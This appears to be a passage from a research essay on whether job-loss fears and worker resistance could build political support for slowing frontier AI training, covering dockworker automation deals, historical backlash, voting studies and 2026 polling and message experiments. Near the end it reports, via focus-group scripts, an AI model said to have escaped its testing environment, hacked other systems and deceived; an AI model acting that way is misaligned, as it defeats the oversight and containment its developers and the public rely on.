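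- New cranes in the storage yard may be operated remotely, but each needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
- A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge the breach.

If the two sides can't agree, the steps before and after an arbitration hearing can take about seven months. So the union can delay a new yard crane and influence its staffing, but cannot veto the crane.

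The ILA wanted a complete ban on automation, telling members during the talks that automation, "whether full or semi", replaces jobs. Employers resisted because the United States has built hardly any new container terminals, and they needed machines to fit more containers into the old ones (Journal of Commerce, 2024). The final contract lets partly automated cranes spread, and the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 to its existing 116, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The contract bans full automation, but the previous one already did (S&P Global, 2023). The strike won a large pay rise and firmer staffing rules, but not the wider ban the union had sought.

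The East Coast union also took compensation. Since 1960, shippers have paid it a royalty on containers to make up for the work that containers removed. The contract sets two royalties of up to a dollar a ton each to supplement wages, and other royalties help pay for health care.

It is hard to judge which coast's workers did better. Daggett's union claims that automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated about 600 jobs. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, cites a study finding that paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. Both could be right if each container needed fewer workers but the automated terminals handled many more containers. AJOT (2023), a trade publication, says West Coast ports gained from accepting machines in the 1960s, while resistance on the East Coast brought no such benefit.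 But trade with Asia was growing quickly then, which would have helped the West Coast anyway.

Few workers who face competition from AI could stop trade along a whole coast by striking. If call-centre staff strike, their employer can route more calls to the software they are striking against. The people with the most direct power over frontier training design its chips, build its data centres and run its experiments, and many of them owe their jobs to the AI boom.

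### Does history predict failure?

Transformer argues that the backlash against AI will probably fail, as the Luddites' did. It finds very few cases in which a guild, union or group of workers entirely blocked a new technology in the long run. In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, asked the ruler of Venice to act against the printing press, which threatened his monastery's income. The ruler ignored him, and readers got cheaper books. In such cases a small group objected loudly to its losses, but many more people benefited, and they gained enough to ignore the objections. AI may likewise leave junior lawyers with fewer openings while everyone else pays lower legal fees.

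The article also gives reasons why AI might be different. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers make up a much larger share of the population than skilled weavers did, and have far more influence over politics and the media. The disruption could also be worse than in the industrial revolution, and new jobs might come too late or not at all. If AI threatened most occupations at once, many of the people benefiting from cheaper services would also fear for their own pay, and the winners might no longer outnumber the losers.

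The article's test is also stricter than safety advocates need. Blocking a technology entirely and permanently is very rare, but a delay of some years might satisfy many of them. The examples are mostly famous technologies, and technologies become famous by spreading, so the list will tend to leave out machines that opponents kept out of use.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that before the industrial revolution, European rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest and had little to gain from the machines. In a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame in 1589 because it would put her subjects out of work. In Frey's account, Britain changed course when merchants and manufacturers gained political power and foreign competition made it dangerous to fall behind. By the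 time of the Luddites, he argues, the government feared losing trade more than the rioters.

Frey's account implies that governments will block AI if they fear unrest more than they fear losing the benefits. Fear of unrest could grow, because people who lose office jobs can vote, and many know how to organise and lobby. But the governments with the most control over frontier AI also have the most to gain from it, in growth, tax revenue and military advantage. The United States and China also face competition from each other, similar to the foreign competition that changed British policy. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, from ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid automation, argues that a country that suppresses such technology will lose investment and jobs to countries that do not.

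That argument is weaker for ports, because cargo bound for New York cannot easily land in Shanghai. This may be why a politician can support dockworkers without giving up much. Donald Trump issued a statement backing the ILA against automation before he returned to office, and Daggett gave him "full credit" for the deal. Trump has not extended that support to slowing AI.

### Slower use and slower invention

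Every clear success in this history delayed the use of a machine. Farmers near the Swing riots held off buying machinery, and a contract bars fully automated cranes from East Coast terminals until at least 2030, though a terminal in Long Beach already uses autonomous cranes and trucks. The East Coast contract binds terminal operators and shipping companies but does not limit what crane makers can develop.

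Blocking a machine in one place can send it elsewhere. Lee took his stocking frame to France after Elizabeth's refusal. It later returned to England and became the basis of the Nottinghamshire knitting trade. Luddites were breaking stocking frames there more than two centuries after Lee invented them.

The fall in patenting near the Swing riots is the only evidence from these cases that resistance slowed invention. The difference was local, and inventors may have worked or filed their patents elsewhere, so England as a whole may not have produced fewer new machines. Resistance may have slowed invention by making nearby customers afraid to buy new machines, which gave people less reason to develop them. Lost sales would have to be very large to slow frontier AI in this way, since investors also help to pay for training.

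None of these cases shows workers stopping the invention of a whole class of machine, but they also didn't test a rule like the training limit that safety advocates want. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786 without anything like a data centre, and a government that wanted to prevent such inventions would have had to watch every workshop in the country. A limit on frontier training would be much easier to enforce, if workers or anyone else could persuade a government to impose one.

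## How workers hit by robots and imports have voted

Most of the Luddites and Captain Swing rioters could not vote. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, recall the economist Wassily Leontief's suggestion that farm machinery might have had a different history if horses could have voted. The workers who lost out to industrial robots and Chinese imports from the 1990s onwards could vote, and researchers have compared how hard they were hit with how they voted. Many of those hit hardest moved to the right, often towards politicians who campaigned against immigration and trade but few of whom offered to restrict robots.

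### Measuring who was hit

Voters often don't know whether they lost their job to a robot, so researchers estimate their exposure to robots instead of asking them. Frey, Berger and Chen did this for 722 local labour markets covering the mainland United States. They multiplied each industry's national rise in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 by its share of local jobs, then added up the results. If carmakers installed ten more robots per thousand workers and no other industry installed any, a place with 20% of its jobs in car making would have an exposure of 2, and a place with 2% would have an exposure of 0.2.

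Frey and colleagues compared these figures with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. A simple comparison could mislead, because a place with many new robots may have had other troubles that turned its voters against the government. They therefore looked for some part of exposure that recent local events could not have caused. In one version, they used each area's mix of industries in 1980. In a second, they also replaced the American robot figures with figures from ten European countries.

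Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used a similar method for imports. They measured how far Chinese goods had entered each industry's market, weighted by that industry's share of local jobs. To exclude changes in American demand, they counted only the import growth that came from China's increasing capacity to export.

### Where the votes went

Before any adjustments, a county with fairly high robot exposure (the 75th percentile) swung towards Donald Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than one with fairly low exposure (the 25th). The gap fell to about 0.4 points after Frey and colleagues adjusted for education, race, industry, Chinese imports and state. Using the 1980 industries raised it again, to about 0.9 points. With all these controls, the European figures predicted American exposure too poorly to be much help. Some doubt therefore remains, because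 areas that specialised in car making in 1980 may have had other problems for decades.

Frey and colleagues also estimated that if robot exposure had grown by only a twentieth as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. This result is fragile. She would have carried Pennsylvania by 0.01 per cent of the vote, and if the true gap were 0.4 points instead of 0.9, only Michigan would have changed hands and Trump would still have won. The comparison also shows only that exposed counties swung further than others, not how the whole country would have voted with fewer robots. The conclusion that robots helped Trump in some places is therefore much safer than the conclusion that they made him president.

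Chinese imports had a broader effect. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010. Autor and colleagues found that congressional districts facing more of this competition became more likely to elect a Republican in every election from 2010 to 2016, with the gains going to conservative Republicans. More exposed counties also shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. But the effect on the party's total share of the congressional vote was small, and in some years negative. Republicans gained votes in close districts, where a small shift can decide the winner, while Democrats gained them in uncompetitive districts.

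The response also differed by race. Places with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and places where most residents were Hispanic or non-white became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive" and warn that dividing the data by race makes false positives more likely. If the pattern is real, it is evidence against the idea that job losses will create one large movement, because the same economic shock pushed different groups of voters towards opposing parties.

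In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. They argue that comparing regions can hide the effect of robots, since automation helps some people in a region and harms others. To measure each person's exposure, they estimated which job that person would probably have had before the robots came, then combined this with how easily a machine could do that job and how fast the country was adopting robots. They didn't use current jobs because a man who left a factory to drive a delivery van would seem safe from factory robots, even though robots may be why he left.

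Support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large gap given average support of about 5 per cent, though most exposed workers still voted for someone else. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less likely to have a permanent contract. The link with the radical right remained after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigration and several other known causes. But their measure of exposure depends partly on education and demographic characteristics, so it could also reflect other reasons why those groups vote as they do.

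*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reports that the radical left gained too, but by much less. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he and his co-authors suspected the decline of trade unions partly explained why the reaction went to the right. They were collecting data on union membership to test this. If they are right, the politics of AI job losses may depend a good deal on whether unions reach the affected workers first.

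### The workers who gained

*Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, covers people who gained from new technology as well as those who lost out. Studies of the losers alone can give the impression that new technology mostly creates angry voters. The paper looks at investment in computers, software and communications equipment, which reached every British industry, whereas more than 90 per cent of the country's robots were in manufacturing. It uses data on about 61,000 people between 1997 and 2017 and compares each person's answers over time as their industry invested more. This removes fixed differences between people, such as family background.

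Each extra £1,000 of this equipment per worker raised a graduate's pay by about 40p an hour and cut the pay of a worker with no qualifications by about 16p. Graduates became more likely to vote and more likely to support the Conservatives, each by about 0.6 percentage points. People who gained also became more likely to support whichever party was in government. Less educated workers moved away from the Conservatives, and there was some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union.

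Gallego and colleagues classed 61 per cent of their 2015 sample as workers with enough education to gain in pay, although some of them also faced a slightly higher risk of unemployment. About 20 per cent were clear losers. The study probably understates the harm, because it leaves out people who had stopped working altogether and unemployed people with no recorded industry. Even so, digital technology seems to have made more British voters contented than angry, which is one reason no government had to choose between computers and staying in power.

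### Why few voters turned against the machines

The election results can't show how many workers would have supported a candidate who promised to limit robots, because voters can only choose among the candidates who run. Frey and colleagues write that Trump "barely mentioned technology at all" in 2016, though he promised to bring back mining and factory jobs that machines had taken long before. British party manifestos also paid little attention to digital technology, and when the Conservatives discussed it, they were almost entirely positive.

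Radical-right parties in Europe came closest to making such an offer. Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny studied 11 countries and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for these parties, mostly at the expense of the mainstream right. In its summary of their paper, the Institute for the Future of Work describes the parties as offering a nostalgic return to a "tech-free 'mythic past'". That might appeal to workers who resent new machines, but it is very different from a law against installing them.

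Workers may also have blamed the wrong thing. A robot and a foreign factory can have the same effect on an assembly line, so workers may not know which one took their jobs. Gallego and Kurer (2022) warn in a review of the research that voters may "misattribute blame". The political scientist Nicole Wu has studied this problem. Ladreit lists her among several researchers who found that automation increased support for limits on immigration and trade, which would not bring back jobs that machines now do.

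Ladreit had 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food company laying off a fifth of its workers. Some versions said that machines would replace the workers, and another gave no reason. Among readers given no reason, those who said they had already lost work to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to want higher tariffs and less immigration. Among readers told that the cause was automation, that difference disappeared. This suggests that some of the hostility to trade and immigrants came from a mistake about what causes job losses.

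But correcting the mistake did not turn people against automation. On average, readers who knew about the automation were no keener to regulate or tax companies than readers who did not, and they did not see automation as particularly unfair. Wu, by contrast, found that reading about automation increased demand for limits on how companies use new technology, according to Ladreit. The experiments are hard to compare. Wu's control group did not read about any layoffs, so some of the effect may have come from the job losses themselves. Ladreit asked about regulating companies in general, not whether they should be free to replace people with robots.

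Mistaken blame can't be the whole explanation either. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work. About 35 per cent said one reason they weren't working was that technology had replaced jobs, slightly more than the 32 per cent who said jobs had gone overseas. Many people were willing to blame technology when a pollster suggested it, but choosing a president for that reason would have required much stronger feelings and a candidate who shared them.

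Trade produced a more direct response. Autor and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Hall showing that import competition made members of Congress more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally strong in safe Republican and safe Democratic seats, and about twice as strong in competitive ones. Autor and colleagues argue that the effects of Chinese imports were easy to recognise because they were concentrated in particular industries and regions. So politicians of both parties may try to restrict something when voters can see that it is taking their jobs.

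### What could be different with AI

The researchers collected all of these data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the studies are evidence about older technology. AI could be easier for laid-off workers to blame, because employers already name it in many layoff announcements, even if it is only an excuse. But a graduate who can't find a job gets no such explanation. Employers may have stopped creating the junior job she would have filled, and she may blame a weak economy or a poor interview.

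AI also gives politicians someone to campaign against. Few voters could name a manufacturer of industrial robots, but the heads of the leading AI companies are regularly in the news. But the companies that lead in the United States are American, so they are harder to attack on nationalist grounds than a factory in China. The politicians who gained most from earlier job losses may therefore find AI an awkward target.

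AI may also hurt the people who did well out of computers. In Britain, those people were graduates, whose pay gains made them more likely to vote and to support the government. If AI takes junior legal, financial and software work, governments could lose some of their most dependable supporters. Graduates are also more likely to vote than people with little education. But some graduates who lose status and income might withdraw from politics rather than become active opponents. Gallego and colleagues found that digital investment either had no effect on turnout among less educated workers or reduced it.

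The effect on elections would depend partly on where the losses fell. Frey and colleagues estimate that robots mattered far more in Michigan, the closest state in 2016, than in Arizona. Many of the office jobs most exposed to AI are in large cities in New York and California, where even a big swing would probably not change who wins the state. But AI could affect many more voters in every state than robots did, because it can reach any job done at a computer. The United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015.

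Even if voters did blame AI, they might not ask for a limit on training. Wu's respondents wanted to protect jobs by limiting how companies used technology. The backlash against imports was similarly about protecting jobs. A tariff makes Chinese furniture more expensive in Ohio, but it does not stop the Chinese factory from developing better machines.

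## What polls say about job fears and safety fears as reasons to slow AI

In May 2026 The Economist and YouGov asked Americans about the pace of AI development, and 71 per cent said it was too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). The question didn't cover what anyone should do about the pace, so the result doesn't measure how many Americans want someone to slow AI down.

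YouGov also asked people how worried they were that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on. A quarter were very worried. Of that group, 74 per cent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 48 per cent of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35 per cent of those who were not worried at all.

People who fear for their household's jobs therefore tend to be more pessimistic about AI, but nearly two-thirds of pessimists are not very worried about their own family's work. Pessimists make up 51 per cent of the public, while very worried pessimists make up about 18.5 per cent (74 per cent of the 25 per cent who are very worried). People who dislike AI for other reasons may also be quicker to believe that it will take jobs, which could explain some of the link.

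### How many people have each worry

In autumn 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth. Sixty-five per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Job losses worried a majority of every party, age group and income group. People were more divided on extinction, which 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans rated as a high risk.

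This supports the expectation that jobs will move more voters than catastrophe, at least if catastrophe means extinction. But 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, again including majorities in every party. Safety campaigners who talk about hacking therefore start with a slightly larger audience than campaigners who talk about jobs.

Much larger shares of people also cite extinction when pollsters ask about concern instead of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on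 their own.

Most people also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March, 70 per cent told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that it would probably mean fewer job opportunities, and in May, 65 per cent told CBS News (2026) that it would decrease the number of jobs in the United States. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

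People also raise job loss without prompting, which is good evidence for campaigners who want to start with jobs. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that job loss was by far the main theme when people described in their own words how they expected AI to change things over five years.

People who could choose both worries generally did. In late September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the government's priorities on AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly worried about job losses, including his own, and imagined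 self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He also mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and did not sound ready to organise against either threat.

### How strongly people feel

Job fears are more widespread than fears of extinction, but the polls don't show that they are stronger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38 per cent were very concerned about human survival, while in YouGov's May poll, 25 per cent were very worried about their household's jobs. The comparison is rough because the polls were four months apart, the later one followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, and one question was about all of humanity while the other was about a single household.

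Many people who worry about jobs worry more for the country than for themselves. In an early 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, reported in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, while 56 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

Even the 56 per cent may be slightly too high. Only 52 per cent were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason, which includes losing one to AI. The small gap suggests that some people worried more because the question mentioned AI.

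Voters consider many other issues more important than AI. Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In a poll about data centres described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, while 21 per cent named job loss. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39 per cent of voters trusted neither party on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more.

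### Does fear for jobs go with wanting a slowdown?

A pollster who wanted to compare the two worries as reasons to slow AI would need to measure support for a training limit separately among people who fear for jobs and people who fear catastrophe. A March survey by CBS News (2026) comes close for jobs. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict AI. But CBS asked whether policy should restrict or promote the *use* of AI, so a rule for employers would have satisfied these respondents.

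The results by age are mixed. In YouGov's poll, adults under 30 worried most about AI replacing jobs they relied on, but they were the least likely to say that AI was moving too fast (64 per cent, against 79 per cent of those aged 65 and over). We would expect the opposite if fear for jobs were the main reason people object to the pace. A later poll, by the Associated Press and NORC in September, found the reverse pattern, with people under 30 more concerned about the pace than people over 60. Young people may have changed their minds, as Gallup found a sharp rise over the past year in the share of them expecting job losses. The samples also differed, since NORC selects its panel at random and YouGov's members sign up themselves.

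Polls about jobs often leave out the option of slowing AI. In March Blue Rose asked 6,594 people to choose between two priorities for the government. Fifty-eight per cent preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and 20 per cent preferred giving those companies incentives to keep innovating and beat the rest of the world. When asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54 per cent chose creating well-paid jobs, 17 per cent chose direct payments and 15 per cent wanted no intervention. Neither question offered the option of saving jobs by stopping AI development.

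Borwein, Magistro and colleagues studied the connection between fears and policies in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly. They asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, including whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups with different beliefs about AI.

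Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes two of the four groups. One expects AI to assist workers and bring consumers lower prices and better products. This group favours helping people adapt through education, retraining or financial support. The other sees AI as a threat and expects companies to replace workers to save money while consumers suffer. This group prefers to delay or stop job losses, possibly through heavy regulation of businesses or bans on certain automated systems.

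The people most afraid of AI's economic effects want restrictions more than compensation, which is encouraging for advocates of a slowdown. However, the restrictions Dolan describes are meant to keep existing jobs as they are, which would not require a limit on AI training.

Borwein and colleagues also found that beliefs about AI followed party lines, and warned that politicians could exploit the division. But Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI is particularly striking". They may disagree partly because the survey questions differed. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers, but 76 per cent of Democrats and only 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. A politician who promises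 to protect workers from AI can therefore appeal to both parties about equally, but may lose some Republicans by also calling for AI to slow down.

### What people mean by "slow down"

Small differences in wording explain some of the variation between polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent, and Blue Rose gives 57 per cent. Both let people answer "not sure", and about 15 per cent did. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent and Blue Rose's to 67 per cent, on either side of YouGov's 71.

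Questions about what to do show much larger effects. In June the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. One option was a ban, which the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes as a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. That is close to a training limit. The alternative was either no regulation or mandatory standards requiring companies to guard against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI escaping human control.

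| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 percentage points when voters could choose strict standards instead. Yet 82 per cent of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The two results do not quite conflict, because the ban would also cover systems that are better than today's but less capable than people. People also agree more readily with a statement when they are not offered an alternative.

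Polls in which large majorities support a pause call for caution, because some of that support might move to mandatory standards if voters could choose them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe. In September 2026, more than two-thirds of likely voters told the polling firm Data for Progress that they agreed with the Sanders and Casar proposal, Common Dreams reported.

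Quinnipiac's September question gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Most voters preferred caution even when a Fox News poll mentioned foreign rivals. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose a careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have favoured the first option, since few people like to say they are against being careful.

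Several of these pollsters have a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute, which ran its own survey, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023. Blue Rose's presentation names no client, but it also reports tests of which videos raise support for Democrats. News organisations and universities ran most of the other polls. Even so, a poll's sponsor does not predict its results very well. The AI Policy Institute published the least encouraging figure for supporters of a ban, and Blue Rose's 57 per cent is the lowest figure for the share of people who think AI is moving too fast.

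A bigger problem is that respondents can take "AI development" to mean several things. An accountant might say it is too fast because her firm keeps introducing tools that do more of her work. She might be content with a rule that stops the firm from using them to replace her. A neighbour who fears that nobody will be able to control the next frontier model would gain nothing from that rule, but might give the same answer and be counted in the same 71 per cent.

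In March 2026, almost 75 per cent of people polled by Ipsos wanted government action to prevent AI job losses and, in a separate question, 66 per cent agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). If everyone answered both questions, at least 41 per cent must have held both views, but they may have wanted a slowdown for reasons other than jobs.

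Quinnipiac and the AI Policy Institute have come closest to asking about a limit on AI training, but their questions give safety as the reason and do not mention jobs. Pollsters could test whether job fears lead to support for such a limit by asking people who fear for their jobs to choose between a rule against replacing staff with AI, a halt to training more powerful models, and guaranteed pay after a layoff.

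## What experiments show about job-loss messages

Warning people about AI taking jobs sometimes makes them want the government to do more, but it has not yet made the public as a whole more willing to sign a petition. Message tests, in which people compare several arguments side by side, are more encouraging for campaigners who want to lead with jobs, but they measure which arguments people prefer, not whether hearing one changes their views or actions.

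### Comparing messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their three versions scored similarly.

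The scores come from maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the strongest and weakest of four messages drawn at random from the 18. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as strongest more often than as weakest, and a score near zero if they pick it as each about equally often. MaxDiff separates messages better than ratings out of ten, since some people would give every message an eight.

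But MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. Someone who would never contact a politician about AI still has to choose a strongest message every time, and her choices count as much as an activist's. The study is evidence that jobs are a better subject for a campaign than extinction, but not that a campaign about jobs would get many people to act. Participants in the message test also weren't asked what they wanted the government to do.

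Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. But three messages can't represent every possible warning about catastrophe, and one poorly performing message can greatly lower a theme's average. The mental health average, for example, rose to about zero when a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real was excluded. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so campaigners who worry about dangerous capabilities may do better to talk about these weapons than about extinction.

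*From catastrophic to concrete*, a joint paper by the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, argues openly that campaigners need to mobilise the public to demand protection from AI risks. The researchers also chose and worded the messages, which gave them some influence over which theme would win. But the result isn't obviously convenient for them, because they say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they found that such warnings work badly on almost everyone else.

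Participants in focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. When the conversation turned to children, however, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides after using AI chatbots were in the news. Google searches for "AI regulation" had also stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered Raine's death. Search data are a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge, but they record people's actual behavior.

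The researchers also looked for the people who might be easiest to mobilise, using a survey of about 10,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. One group, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs and use AI heavily. They join protests much more often than average, and are twice as likely as others to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. Some of the office workers who feel most exposed to AI therefore already protest. But the researchers singled out this group partly because its members were both worried and politically active, so the overlap isn't evidence that the worry caused the activity.

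Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that also guard against catastrophe. Their main example is suicide. A government that wanted to protect children from chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and could later extend those tests to dangerous capabilities. Although jobs did best in the message test, this argument is harder to make for jobs than for harm to children. The usual responses to a layoff are severance, retraining or a rule about staffing, and none of them requires anyone to examine the model.

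### Moving from jobs to catastrophe

A campaigner could also start with jobs and then talk about catastrophe. The research firm Engagious tried this in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The sequence begins with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then describes a real incident in which AI escaped human control, followed by possible catastrophes and finally the case for regulation.

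The first-round script moved from present problems to catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its testing environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The case is known by the name of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophe then no longer sounded like scaremongering.

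Talking about jobs and other present problems was therefore not enough to make conservatives take catastrophe seriously, but the story of a rogue AI seems to have done so. Telling that story is closer to the accident leveraging that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose than to the plan to use unemployment. Jobs were also only one of several present problems in the script, which might have worked as well without mentioning them.

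Focus groups can show why an argument fails. For example, the line that AI makes people dumber did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. But a few groups can't show what share of voters would react the same way, and they can't isolate the effect of one change. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced the line about dumber people with one about dehumanisation, and admitted in the script that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either change could have helped. Outside a focus group, voters rarely hear a whole argument in order, and a company's advertisement may interrupt it.

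Engagious tested six policies:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

Participants supported these policies in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. None of the six policies would cap frontier training, though tests might delay a release and export controls could slow training abroad. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

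### A politician's warning about jobs

A randomised experiment can test whether a message changes people's minds. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician, or no speech. They had publicly registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

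The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the gains going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote automation and AI.

Among people who read no speech, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading a pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic speech were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when giving their reasons. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by about 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States. The increase in Germany was under 3 points, which could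 easily be chance.

Demand for intervention is vague, and the speeches did little to make it more specific. Battiston and colleagues asked about nine policies, from a universal income to breaking up large technology companies. Support for redistribution, education, and constraints on technology companies rose slightly after all three speeches, including the one praising AI, so pessimism about jobs can't explain the rise. A tax on robots was an exception, though, with more support from readers of the pessimistic speech than from readers of the optimistic one.

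The researchers then asked whether people would sign a petition on Change.org. People could choose one of three petitions, each matching one of the speeches, or none. The table shows how each speech changed their answers, in percentage points, compared with reading no speech. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Speech | Any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
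|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimistic | −3.0* | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3* |
| Balanced | −3.5* | −3.4* | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

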